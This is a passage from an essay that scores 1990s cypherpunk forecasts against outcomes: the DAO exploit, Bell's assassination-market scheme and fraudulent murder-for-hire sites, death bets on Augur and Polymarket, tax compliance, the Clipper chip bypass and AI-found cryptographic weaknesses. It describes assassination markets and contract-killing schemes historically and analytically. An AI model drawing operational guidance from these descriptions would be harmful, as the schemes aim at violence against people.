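On June 17 someone began to empty the fund. When an investor withdrew money, the DAO's program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker had written a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as it received each payment. The balance hadn't changed yet, so the DAO kept paying. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

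In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this wasn't theft, because the attacker had only used the contract as written. That argument is hard to rebut if the code was the whole agreement.

Most of Ethereum's users didn't accept the argument. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In July, most of the network switched to a new version of the software that moved the money to a program where investors could collect refunds. A minority thought nobody should interfere with a contract after the event. They kept the old ledger going, and it still exists as Ethereum Classic.

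In 1997 Szabo called the vending machine a primitive ancestor of the smart contract. He noted that such a machine is safe only if breaking in would cost more than the money inside. The DAO failed that test badly, because a single programmer who noticed the mistake could take tens of millions of dollars.

People have overruled smart contracts since then too. In May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of Sui's computers froze about $160 million of it by refusing to process the thief's transactions. They then voted to return the money. Such rescues are unusual. Thieves stole about $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis, although the largest theft was from a company, the exchange Bybit.

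The legal scholar Langvardt (2023) calls it a "founding myth" of cryptocurrency that autonomous software lets capital markets escape public regulation, and writes that the myth "has never quite borne out". The DAO and Cetus support that judgment, because in both cases identifiable people could change the outcome once the loss was big enough. Szabo had claimed less, since he wanted only to minimize the need for trusted intermediaries.

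### Bell's forecast

*Assassination Politics* (Bell 1997), first posted in parts in 1995 and 1996, proposed anonymous wagers on the deaths of officials. Members of the public would contribute to a prize for whoever correctly predicted the date. A killer could win by making the prediction come true, and nobody would know who had paid or who had collected.

Bell calculated that if one American in a thousand gave a dollar, the prize would reach $250,000. He thought hardly anyone above county commissioner would then risk staying in office. Foreign leaders would face the same threat, he argued, so countries might not need armies.

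In January 1996 Bell told the mailing list that such systems were technologically inevitable. He said good encryption, a worldwide network and untraceable digital cash would "automatically" produce them, and a system that operated anywhere could operate everywhere. He described the US government's decision to develop the internet as slow-motion suicide, with the trigger pulled in the 1960s and death following about 40 years later. That puts the government's end between 2000 and 2009.

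May's forecast became bolder over time. In 1988 he wrote only that anonymous markets would make a trade in assassinations possible. By 1994 he called the implications "inevitable" and expected them to put "the fear of God into politicians". He also thought police would find it almost impossible to run stings against people who wanted to hire a killer.

### Getting caught

Some list members had doubts from the start. On September 9, 1994, Doug Cutrell wrote that it might become "completely risk free" to order someone's death, a remark that May included in the *Cyphernomicon*. Mike McNally disagreed the same day. He wrote that encryption removed perhaps one of the ways police might discover a crime but left plenty of others, and that large secret groups would be as vulnerable as ever to betrayal by their members.

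The record strongly supports McNally. Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, is the most prominent example. Prosecutors said he had paid about $730,000 to have six people killed, including an employee he suspected of theft and a man who was threatening to expose the site's users. May had expected this kind of private enforcement among people who can't go to court. Nobody died; an undercover federal agent staged one of the killings, and a swindler apparently kept the rest of the money. Ulbricht never stood trial for ordering the killings, and prosecutors dropped the only charge for doing so in 2018.

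Murder-for-hire sites have also turned out to be frauds. Slashdot's *How a Fake Murder-For-Hire Site Led To Real Convictions* summarizes a *Harper's* article by Brian Merchant about one such operation. A customer paid the operation in bitcoin to have his wife killed, and eventually killed her himself. He tried to make her death look like suicide, but investigators matched the payment to a key on his hard drive, and a court convicted him of murder in January 2018. Longreads, which excerpted Merchant's article, reported that police had arrested eight people for ordering murders through the same operator's sites.

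Bell had promised killers a "mathematical certainty" of staying anonymous, but bitcoin could not provide this because its transactions can be traced. Even a privacy coin would not have helped Ulbricht, because the killers he thought he was hiring were an undercover agent and a swindler.

These cases don't rule out successful killings that police never connected to an online payment. But they show that customers leave evidence outside the payment system and can't tell a killer from a fraud.

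### Who would pay, and who would keep the money

In the January 1996 debate, a list member predicted that the government would quickly shut down anyone who organized Bell's system. Bell replied that a thousand people could run it together without knowing one another's names.

The economist Robert Murphy explained in 2002 why Bell's scheme wouldn't work. Anonymous organizers could simply keep the money, and a killer they cheated couldn't realistically go to the police. Organizers with public reputations would be easier to trust, but the government could find and arrest them. A drug buyer can at least inspect the goods, but a killer in Bell's scheme would have to do the work first and hope to be paid.

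Murphy also doubted that many people would contribute. A single $10 donation would almost never decide whether an official lived or died, but it could bring the donor a long prison sentence, so even people who wanted the official dead would leave it to others to pay.

He then asked why nothing had happened in the six years since Bell had called the system inevitable. In March 1996 an anonymous list member had claimed that people were already building such a system, but no public sign of it appeared.

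The first known attempt came in 2013. That November, SiliconANGLE's *Death by Bitcoin* reported that a new hidden website, Assassination Market, was collecting bitcoin as bounties for the deaths of political leaders. The largest fund was worth about $75,000 at the time, less than a third of what Bell had expected one in a thousand Americans to contribute together. All the officials whom reporters identified as targets were still alive in November 2026. The site appeared to be defunct by 2015, and someone cashed out the deposits in 2018.

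The contributors got nothing and someone else ended up with their money, which is very close to what Murphy predicted. But the police never announced an arrest, so the case doesn't support the prediction that governments would quickly shut down any organizer.

Augur, a betting system that opened on Ethereum in July 2018, let people bet without having to trust an organizer. Anyone could create a bet, a program held the stakes, and owners of Augur's currency reported the results. Within weeks, users had created bets on whether certain public figures would die by the end of the year. The developers said they had no power to remove these bets.

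Hardly anyone traded on these bets, and no evidence connects them to an attack. Augur's software held the money, so fear of dishonest organizers can't fully explain the lack of interest. That makes Murphy's argument about donors more plausible, but the test was weak because few people were using Augur for anything.

### Bets on the fall of Iran's leader

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had already raised similar fears. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated contract killings with May on the Extropians' mailing list, later helped design a Pentagon-funded market in forecasts about the Middle East. The Pentagon canceled it in July 2003, the day after two senators objected that it would let people bet on terrorism and assassination. Since 2011, American rules have prohibited exchanges from listing contracts on assassination, terrorism or war.

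On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. The two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, were taking bets on when he would leave office. Polymarket, whose main exchange operates outside American regulation and settles bets on a blockchain, paid the people who had bet on his departure. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had an exception for death in its rules, so it settled the contracts at the last price before he died instead of paying the full dollar. Customers sued for the difference, and Kalshi replied that it didn't want people to profit from a death. Members of Congress proposed banning bets on war and death.

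There is no evidence that any of these bets caused the killing. Two governments carried it out in a war they had their own reasons to start, and the tens of millions of dollars in bets were trivial compared with the cost of the war. To show that a market caused a death, an investigator would need evidence that someone planned or joined the attack for the winnings, not just that a market existed and the person then died.

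The betting suggests that some people made money from secrets. Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis company, identified six Polymarket accounts that made about $1 million by betting that the US would strike by February 28. Earlier in February, Israeli prosecutors had charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on Polymarket. If the accusations are true, these people profited from attacks that others had already decided to carry out, which is different from paying for an attack.

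The most direct link between these markets and a threat of violence came in March 2026, when people who had bet on whether an Iranian missile would hit Israel threatened to kill a *Times of Israel* reporter unless he changed his account of where one had landed. His report could decide who won. Murphy had pointed out a related weakness in 2002, that a government could lie about the date of an official's death. Like smart contracts, bets depend on information from outside, and large stakes give people a reason to falsify it.

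### Whether killing officials ends governments

Several objections on the mailing list were moral. In September 1996 Simon Spero called Bell's proposal impossible to defend from a libertarian position. *Anonymous trashing of Assassination Politics* (Bell, 1996) quotes and answers an anonymous critic who found the proposal immoral and expected newspapers to use it to discredit all privacy technology. Bell wanted every government on earth "to come crashing down in a heap", and he was surprised that an anarchist would reject a system that might bring anarchy "in record time".

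These objections don't show that the forecast was wrong, but E. Allen Smith raised a more relevant one, that groups with no interest in liberty could run the same kind of system. Bell conceded that they might, and gave anti-abortion activists as an example. Murphy went further, arguing that if anonymous killings could drive officials from office, they could also drive out any employer who planned layoffs, and the result would be nothing like the peaceful society Bell expected.

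Murphy also thought that a wave of killings would strengthen the government. He was writing less than a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Americans had readily accepted new police powers. Adam Young, another libertarian who joined the 2002 debate, gave older examples. Between 1894 and 1901, anarchists killed a French president, a Spanish prime minister, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president. Governments responded with harsher laws, which the public mostly supported.

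Five killings in seven years were far too few to test Bell's theory, but he had predicted that the threat alone would empty most offices. Israel recently threatened to kill whoever became Iran's next supreme leader, but a successor took the post within two weeks.

*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. The death of an autocrat made a move toward democracy more likely, while the death of a democratic leader had no clear effect on the country's institutions. Killing a leader can therefore change how a country is governed, but this is a much smaller effect than ending government.

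### Scores for software and force

| | Software that carries out agreements | Anonymous wagers on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2 | 1 |
| Timing | About 17 years late | Missed (2009 at the latest) |
| Mechanism | 1 | 0 |
| Consequence | 1 | 0 |

Szabo set no deadline and wrote that smart property "may be a ways off", so the timing score for software is based on May's manifesto, which promised electronic contracts between strangers by the summer of 1998. Ethereum started 17 years later, in July 2015. Bell gave a date only for the end of the US government, which still exists.

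Smart contracts exist, and the lending programs work much as Szabo described. His forecast loses a point for mechanism because the lender ended up controlling the lock in his main example, the car, and because people have reversed the results of some contracts. A 1 for consequences is slightly generous. Enforcement now costs very little for one kind of loan, but fraud remains common, and most businesses still rely on ordinary contracts and courts.

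Bell's forecast gets a 1 for outcome because a site of the kind he described did open, although there is no sign it ever paid anyone and no government has fallen because of such a site. May's weaker claim, that such markets would be possible, gets the same score. The mechanism scores 0 because contributors didn't come forward in large numbers and no known killer collected a prize.

Szabo's forecast did better partly because it depended on far fewer things going right. A lending program is useful to its first few customers even if nobody else adopts it. It holds the collateral from the start, so nobody has to find the borrower or trust anyone's promise. Governments also had no urgent reason to destroy it.

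For Bell's forecast to come true, someone had to open a market, enough people had to pay into it, killers had to trust it, officials had to resign, and their posts had to stay empty. Even if each step had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. Bell called the result inevitable because he thought the technology would soon be ready, but only the first step depended on the technology.

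## Taxes, encryption bans and surveillance

Bell expected officials to leave government out of fear, while May expected governments to run short of money. He told Kelly that in the long term the technology "nukes tax collection", according to Elon University's excerpt from *Out of Control*. In *The Cyphernomicon*, May put a severe loss of tax revenue first among the likely effects of strong encryption, and expected welfare and other public spending to suffer.

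May also wrote that he had "never claimed the tax system will collapse totally, or overnight", so a fair test of his forecast is whether tax revenue has fallen a lot.

### Tax revenue since the early 1990s

The 30 years that May allowed for judging the predictions ended in 2024. That year, average tax revenue in the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries reached 34.1 percent of GDP, the highest share the OECD has recorded, according to provisional figures in its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The share ranged from 18.3 percent in Mexico to 45.2 percent in Denmark. In the United States it is about a quarter of GDP now, as it was in the early 1990s. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* shows tax revenue in low-income countries rising from around 10 percent of GDP in the early 1990s to about 13 percent by 2023.

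Income hidden from the tax authorities may also be missing from GDP, so the ratio could hold steady while part of the economy disappeared from both figures. Estimates of tax compliance are a useful second check. In 1994, May thought compliance was already dropping. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, estimates that people and businesses paid about 84 percent of what they owed voluntarily and on time in 2001, and about 85 percent in 2022. These estimates rely partly on audits, which can miss well-hidden income, but they show no sign of a collapse.

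May could reply that he never expected most people to take part, and that a small group could greatly reduce revenue by hiding its money, since the richest 1 percent of Americans pay roughly 40 percent of federal income tax. He also forecast that tax havens would flourish after about 1999. They did, but mainly through bank secrecy and shell companies. From 2017, more than 100 governments began to exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that households still held offshore wealth equal to about a tenth of world GDP, but that only about a quarter of it escaped tax, compared with nearly all of it in the 2000s.

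### Where digital money meets banks, wages and goods

Most tax doesn't depend on the government seeing the payment. An employer reports each worker's wages and sends part of them to the government before paying the worker. According to the IRS, Americans fail to report only about 1 percent of this income, compared with 55 percent of income that nobody else reports. Encrypting a payment doesn't hide it from the government if the employer has already reported it. Taxes on labor also drove the 2024 record, according to the OECD (2025).

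The employer could agree to keep quiet, but it would lose a tax deduction. Suppose a company secretly pays a consultant $10,000 in untraceable money, and the consultant would have owed 30 percent in tax. The consultant saves $3,000. The company can't deduct the secret payment from its profits, so at a tax rate of 21 percent it pays $2,100 more. Together they gain $900, and both risk prosecution. The deal is much more attractive when the customer is a private household, which has nothing to deduct. Households were paying builders and cleaners in cash long before the cypherpunks.

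One of May's own examples of tax evasion shows how little encryption adds. Alice sells a product design for a million dollars, hides the fee, and collects it over 20 years as a "consultant" to the company holding her money. May admitted that this needed only "some discreet lawyers".

Cryptocurrency gave people a new way to hide gains, and at first they used it. In each year from 2013 to 2015, fewer than 1,000 Americans reported bitcoin gains or losses to the IRS on the usual form, although Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had millions of customers. The IRS asked a court for Coinbase's records rather than trying to break any encryption, and in 2017 the court ordered the company to hand over details of about 13,000 customers.

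Reporting has since become routine. American exchanges must report customers' sales made from January 2025 onward. For assets bought from 2026 onward, they must also report what the customer originally paid. In January 2026, exchanges in the European Union and several dozen other places began collecting data under an international OECD standard, and tax authorities are due to start swapping the data in 2027. But in April 2025 Congress repealed a rule that would have extended reporting to programs that trade without a company in the middle. In a 2024 study of Norwegian investors, Tom Meling and colleagues found that most failed to declare their cryptocurrency, even when they used exchanges that share data with the government. Most of those who didn't declare it owed little tax on it.

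May anticipated much of this, listing rules that would make businesses disclose every transaction, taxpayer numbers for everyone on a network, and tax withheld from consultants' pay. He was right that such records were unlikely to stop all evasion, but a government can lose 15 percent of the tax it is owed and still collect a record amount. Kelly's rival forecast, that the tax authorities would keep finding new ways to watch, was better.

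### The Clipper chip and export controls

Governments also tried to limit encryption itself. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with a warrant. It worked like this:

1. The two telephones agreed on a secret key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypted the conversation with that key.
3. The chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key, locked with another key unique to that chip.
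4. Police with a warrant read the serial number, collected one half of the chip's key from each of two government agencies, and used it to unlock the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the third step. The receiving chip checked the block with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could send random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then use the government's encryption without giving the government a working copy of the key. Few people bought the telephones anyway, and by 1996 the plan was effectively dead.

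Export controls lasted longer. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies usually sold foreigners versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, tried enough of them on borrowed computers to find the right one in eight days. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Zimmermann after PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case in January 1996. By then, his supporters had published the program's code as a printed book, which they could legally export.

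In January 2000 the US government let companies export ordinary encryption products of any strength after a review. American firms had complained that they were losing sales, and online shops needed encryption to protect card numbers. May had predicted something close to this in 1994, writing that encryption would be so mixed with ordinary traffic that any attempt to stop it would hurt business. He gave less weight to lawsuits and lobbying, which also helped loosen the export rules.

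### The ban that McCullagh expected

In the message that May answered with his fork in the road, McCullagh predicted that bans on anonymity and encryption would follow an attack such as a bombing in Washington that fall. He expected the head of the FBI to claim that the terrorists had used encrypted phone calls.

In September 1997, without any bombing to prompt it, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to ban the sale of encryption that didn't give the police immediate access. The bill never became law. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were far worse than the one McCullagh had imagined. Within days Senator Judd Gregg called for compulsory access to encrypted messages, but he gave up the idea about a month later. The Patriot Act, which passed that October, widened the government's surveillance powers but left encryption legal.

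McCullagh did better on anonymity, though no Western democracy has banned it outright. Britain has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages since July 2025, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025. Age checks usually require adults to prove something about themselves too. In a forecast few people remember, May suggested in 1994 that governments might demand "age credentialing" to keep minors out of parts of the network.

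May was wrong that the authorities could not force a suspect to disclose an encryption key. He thought this clear "on balance", although he noted that nobody had really tested the question. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for a key has been a crime since 2007, punishable by up to two years in prison, or five in some cases. American courts still disagree with one another about whether a suspect can be forced to disclose a key.

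Authoritarian governments have gone much further. May thought that even a totalitarian police state would probably fail to stop these trends, and China is a test of that prediction. China requires real names for phone numbers and online accounts, and it banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021. Most digital payments go through two apps that tie accounts to real identities. Some cryptocurrency trading continues underground, but the state can still monitor the great majority of economic activity.

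### Access disputes in 2025 and 2026

Democratic governments have mostly stopped trying to control what people do on their own computers and now pressure the companies that supply encryption. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups that Apple itself could not read. Apple responded in February by withdrawing that protection from new British users. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order covering only British users' data.

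The European Union has spent years on a proposal to make messaging services scan private messages for images of child abuse. Scanning would have to happen on the user's phone, before the app encrypts the message, so it would not require breaking the encryption. In November 2025, the member governments agreed on a version that left scanning voluntary, and negotiations with the European Parliament continued in 2026.

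Neither dispute led to a ban, but the British case shows a weakness in May's argument. He wrote in 1996 that nobody could make tens of thousands of individual Linux machines comply with a wiretapping law. That is still true, but most people don't run their own encryption, so a government can send an order to one company instead of trying to inspect millions of phones.

### More encryption and more surveillance

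Encryption has become far more common than most cypherpunks could have hoped in 1994. The share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from roughly 30 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2020. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished giving a billion users encryption that its own staff can't undo, and few of those users had to do anything to get it.

Surveillance grew over the same years. In 2013 Edward Snowden's documents showed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The agency was also spending about $250 million a year on a program that included weakening commercial encryption products. Another law lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages with the help of American companies. The number of targets under that law rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 290,000 in 2024.

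Encryption and surveillance could grow together because encryption protects much less than people tend to assume. It hides what a message says while it travels. The phone company still knows where the phone is, the messaging service may know who wrote to whom, and anyone who gets into the phone can read everything on it. From 2018 to 2021, the FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service used by criminals. The encryption worked, but the service also sent a copy of each message to the police, who collected about 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests.

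Surveillance sometimes gave people a reason to encrypt. After Snowden's disclosures, large internet companies encrypted the links between their data centers. In 2024 Chinese hackers got into American phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, and officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging apps. So neither of May's two alternatives, the surveillance state or the libertarian society, came about alone, and surveillance and encryption each succeeded partly because of the other.

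### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

"Without a doubt, this stuff is unbreakable," May told Kelly. He was more careful in *The Cyphernomicon*, where he called that word "dangerous" and wrote that "all crypto is economics". Someone can bribe a person who knows the key, and a computer could in principle try every key, though that might take more energy than the universe contains. Such estimates can be wrong. In April 1994 about 600 volunteers broke a message that RSA's inventors had published as a challenge in 1977, when one of them expected the job to take quadrillions of years.

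A more serious warning came in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the "post-quantum" standards, which the American government published in 2024 to resist future quantum computers. The companies are keeping their methods secret and haven't named the systems affected.

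The NSA had given some clues three days earlier, when it told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the NSA asked operators to look for most kinds of elliptic curve, a common basis for public-key encryption, but accepted two of the larger ones and RSA as temporary replacements. Valsorda concludes that the widely used 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem that RSA's security probably depends on.

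Some people who know more are less relaxed about RSA. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He may also have been thinking of quantum computers, since a large enough one would break both.

The best general attack that cryptographers knew of on an *N*-bit curve takes about 2^(*N*/2) steps. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) relays speculation that a new method needs only about 2^(*N*/3). For a 256-bit curve, that would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^85, a factor of roughly 9 trillion. Cook estimates that breaking one key would still cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of ten. With the new method, breaking a 384-bit curve would take about 2^128 steps,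 as many as the older attack needs for a 256-bit curve.

If the rumor is right, a government would have the resources to break a few very valuable keys but not to read everyone's messages. That would fit the official wording, since *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes American agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Attacks tend to improve, though. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration asked them to pause the work.

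Users can respond by switching to stronger encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. But switching doesn't protect messages already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic to read later. For somebody who wrote under a pseudonym and wants to keep their identity hidden for life, that risk matters more than whether the encryption is safe today.

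Bitcoin is harder to repair because no company can upgrade it for everyone. Its payments rely on signatures from a 256-bit curve, and anyone who could work out a secret key from the public one could spend the owner's coins. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a plunge in cryptocurrency prices that week, and *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports bitcoin at a two-year low. Owners of four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year moved their coins to safer addresses, which people who have lost their keys can't do.

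The post-quantum standards may also need replacing eventually. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate attack on the mathematics behind two of them. Otto reports that the company sees no practical danger but is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Valsorda thinks the result should reassure people, because it suggests the AI companies have been looking for weaknesses there and found nothing worse.

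So "unbreakable" only ever meant that no attack known at the time could break the encryption. The December findings don't show that governments can now read whatever they like, and the NSA, which designed the Clipper chip's cipher, is urging people to adopt stronger encryption as fast as they can. But "Encryption always wins" is too simple, because users have to keep replacing their encryption before somebody finds a practical attack on it.

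### Scores for taxes, encryption and bans

| | Starved tax revenues (May) | Encryption spreads despite governments (May) | Bans on anonymity and encryption without a government key (McCullagh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Timing | Missed (2024) | About 1.5 years late | Not scored |
| Mechanism | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Consequence | 0 | 1 | Not scored |

The tax forecast gets a 0 for outcome because revenue rose. Welfare spending did not collapse either. May's milder claim, that people would hide more assets, would get a 1, since many did hide cryptocurrency gains. The deadline is the 30 years he set for judging the predictions in general, which is generous for a development he tied to the years after 1999. The mechanism gets a 0 because governments could tax wages, bank accounts and sales without tracing every payment.

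May's forecast that encryption would spread is among his best. Timing is measured from the manifesto's deadline, the summer of 1998, to the relaxation of export controls in January 2000. He was right that encryption's value to business would make a ban too expensive. The consequence gets a 1 because encryption has made wiretaps less useful, as he expected, but governments have found many other ways to watch people. The weaknesses found in 2026 don't change these marks, because strong encryption is still legal and available. The marks would change if governments could read most messages cheaply and users had no safe alternative.

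McCullagh gets a 1 for mechanism because a terrorist attack did lead to calls for a ban. He offered the fall of 1996 only as an example, so there is no deadline to score. The ban never came, so there are no consequences to score either.

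## The total score, and how other forecasters did

Leaving out McCullagh, who expected the cypherpunks to lose, the four groups contain nine forecasts.

| Forecast | Outcome | Timing | Mechanism | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money without a bank | 2 | 10 years late | 0 | 0 |
| Money untraceable on both sides | 1 | 16 years late | 0 | 0 |
| Markets in illegal goods | 2 | 13 years late | 1 | 0 |
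| Markets in stolen personal data | 2 | 4 years late | 1 | 1 |
| Markets in company and state secrets | 1 | Not scored | 0 | 0 |
| Software that carries out agreements | 2 | 17 years late | 1 | 1 |
| Anonymous wagers on deaths | 1 | Missed | 0 | 0 |
| Starved tax revenues | 0 | Missed | 0 | 0 |
| Encryption spreads despite governments | 2 | 1.5 years late | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 18 | Median 11.5 years late | 5 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

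The cypherpunks earned 72 percent of the possible points for outcome, and only the tax forecast failed completely.

The median in the timing column covers the six forecasts that eventually came true, none of them early, and it hides a large gap between two groups. Encryption and the trade in stolen data needed only tools that people already had, and were at most four years late. The other four needed Bitcoin or systems that borrowed its ideas, and were 10 to 17 years late. Those four delays mostly come from one mistake, because the cypherpunks didn't realize how hard it would be to run money without a bank.

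The score for mechanism is 28 percent, or 33 percent if Dai's design for money replaces May's and Chaum's. The score for consequences is 17 percent, and no forecast got full marks for them. Part of the drop from the outcome score comes from the method, since something that never arrives can't work as described or change society. But the five forecasts with a 2 for outcome got only half of the points for mechanism and 30 percent of the points for consequences.

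### Changing what counts

Another scorer might leave out some of these forecasts or weight them differently. Four alternatives give these results:

| | Outcome | Mechanism | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine forecasts | 72% | 28% | 17% |
| Without May's texts (five forecasts) | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Without the vaguest claims (seven forecasts) | 71% | 29% | 14% |
| Linked forecasts as one (three groups) | 86% | 47% | 28% |
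| Full marks only | 56% | 11% | 0% |

Without May's forecasts, five remain, from Dai, Hughes, Szabo and Bell. Dai gets a 1 for the mechanism of money without a bank. Hughes gets a 1 for how encryption spread, because he expected volunteers to give the software away, but companies did most of the work. The forecasts about anonymous markets and tax are removed. John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also wrote in 1993 that paying tax "might become more or less voluntary", according to Elon University, but he called this only "imaginable", so no outcome could prove him wrong. Almost all of the timing scores are removed too, because the 1998 deadline was May's.

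May predicted markets "in information of all kinds", which could cover nearly anything. Dropping the two vague claims, on stolen data and on secrets, hardly changes the totals, because one scored well and the other badly.

The nine forecasts rest on about three premises. One forecast assumes that governments can't stop encryption. Two, money without a bank and self-executing software, assume that strangers can keep shared accounts with nobody in charge. The other six assume that untraceable payment will be easy to get. Averaging within each group and then across the groups raises all three scores, because most of the low marks are in the group of six. But it also gives the single encryption forecast a third of the total weight, and three groups are too few for a reliable percentage.

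The ranking of the columns stays the same under every change, but the mechanism score varies from 11 to 47 percent. None of these changes corrects for the use of famous texts, which probably makes every score too high.

### Denning and key escrow

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was among the best-known defenders of the Clipper chip. She supported key escrow, in which a third party keeps a spare key to encrypted data and releases it under a court order. In March 1994 she wrote in *D.Denning Reply* that the government's escrow standard "may succeed and become ubiquitous". It did neither, and *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a study of American encryption policy, calls the chip "late, unlamented".

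Her later forecast was broader. Denning (1996), in *The future of cryptography*, answered May directly. She argued that crypto anarchy was not inevitable, because industry was beginning to accept key escrow. She expected several incentives to help:

- Companies could export strong encryption if it included escrow, so they could sell the same product at home and abroad.
- Users would want a spare key. A company in Utah that recovered locked files was getting about 18 calls a day, a third of them about employees who had left on bad terms without handing over their passwords.
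- The government would buy escrow products, and other people would then need them to communicate with those who had them.

Denning also admitted that voluntary escrow might fail, because it added to costs and PGP was spreading quickly. She suggested that governments could then license encryption products and ban the distribution of unlicensed ones.

She was right that crypto anarchy was not inevitable, so she gets a 2 for outcome. The claim was cautious, because she would have been right whatever prevented crypto anarchy. She gets a 0 for mechanism, because key escrow had almost nothing to do with preventing it.

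Denning's forecast about escrow deserves a 1 for outcome. Apple holds the keys to most customers' cloud backups by default, partly so that people who forget their passwords don't lose their data, and it can hand over the contents under a court order. This is a near miss at best, but Bell also got a 1 for a site that apparently never paid anyone. Denning gets another 1 for mechanism, because she was right about lost keys but wrong about exports and government purchases.

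The cypherpunks were unimpressed by her argument. In a January 1996 message that May quoted, Peter Monta told the list that it amounted to saying escrow would work if everyone agreed to it. This was a good objection, but it applied equally to digital cash, which is of little use until many people accept it.

Denning took her list of dangers, which included tax evasion, espionage and contract killings, largely from May. She warned that the effects on public safety and economic stability "could be devastating". Encryption then spread without escrow, and the predicted harms were mostly much smaller than she feared. The record therefore counts against her warnings as well as May's hopes, since both overestimated what encryption would do to the state.

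Denning did look for evidence. At the invitation of a research center in Washington, she and William Baugh studied how organized criminals and terrorists used encryption (Denning and Baugh, 1997, *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Most of the investigations they learned about had succeeded despite the encryption, for example because the police found the key.

That June, Rodger (1997), in *Administration Supporter Having Second Thoughts On Encryption Plan*, reported that Denning now had doubts and would not back the government's plans. Denning (1997) replied in *Declaration on Encryption Policy* that her position "has not changed but is often misinterpreted", so she may have changed her mind less than the headline suggested. Her marks are the same either way because they depend on her forecasts, not on the policy she supported.

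### Other forecasts from the same years

Elon University's database contains several other forecasts about the same questions. In one from 1994, Lance Hoffman and three co-authors wrote that digital cash would need government approval before businesses and the public fully accepted it, and that the government might demand access to transaction records to prevent "perfect crimes". Both parts hold up well. Exchanges have to identify their customers, and the United States now has a law specifically for stablecoins. Hoffman gets a 2 for outcome but only a 1 for mechanism, because approval, though possibly necessary, wasn't enough. DigiCash failed even though a licensed American bank was issuing its money.

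In a January 1995 article excerpted by Elon University, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said, "Criminals will love digital cash." He was right, as criminals later used it to trade on Silk Road and collect ransomware payments.

| Forecast | Outcome | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Denning: crypto anarchy is not inevitable | 2 | 0 |
| Denning: key escrow gains acceptance | 1 | 1 |
| Hoffman: digital cash needs government approval | 2 | 1 |
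| Schneier: criminals will love digital cash | 2 | 2 |
| Kelly: tax authorities find new ways to watch payments | 2 | 2 |
| McCullagh: governments ban anonymity and encryption without a government key | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The other forecasters scored about as well as the cypherpunks on outcome and twice as well on mechanism, but the comparison favors the other forecasters. Schneier only had to assume that criminals like money that is hard to trace, while the cypherpunks forecast a worldwide currency without a bank, which most people in 1988 would have thought very unlikely. Good forecasts are also easy to find in so large a database once the results are known.

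A fairer comparison uses only the questions on which the two sides disagreed. May was right about escrow, on which he disagreed with Denning, and about a ban, on which he disagreed with McCullagh. Kelly was right about taxes and Denning about crypto anarchy, and May was wrong about both. Hoffman's dispute with the cypherpunks is closer to a draw, because Bitcoin runs without anyone's approval but most people buy it through regulated companies. The cypherpunks were right in the disputes about whether governments could control encryption, but wrong in those about what would happen to governments as a result.

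### Science fiction writers and futurists

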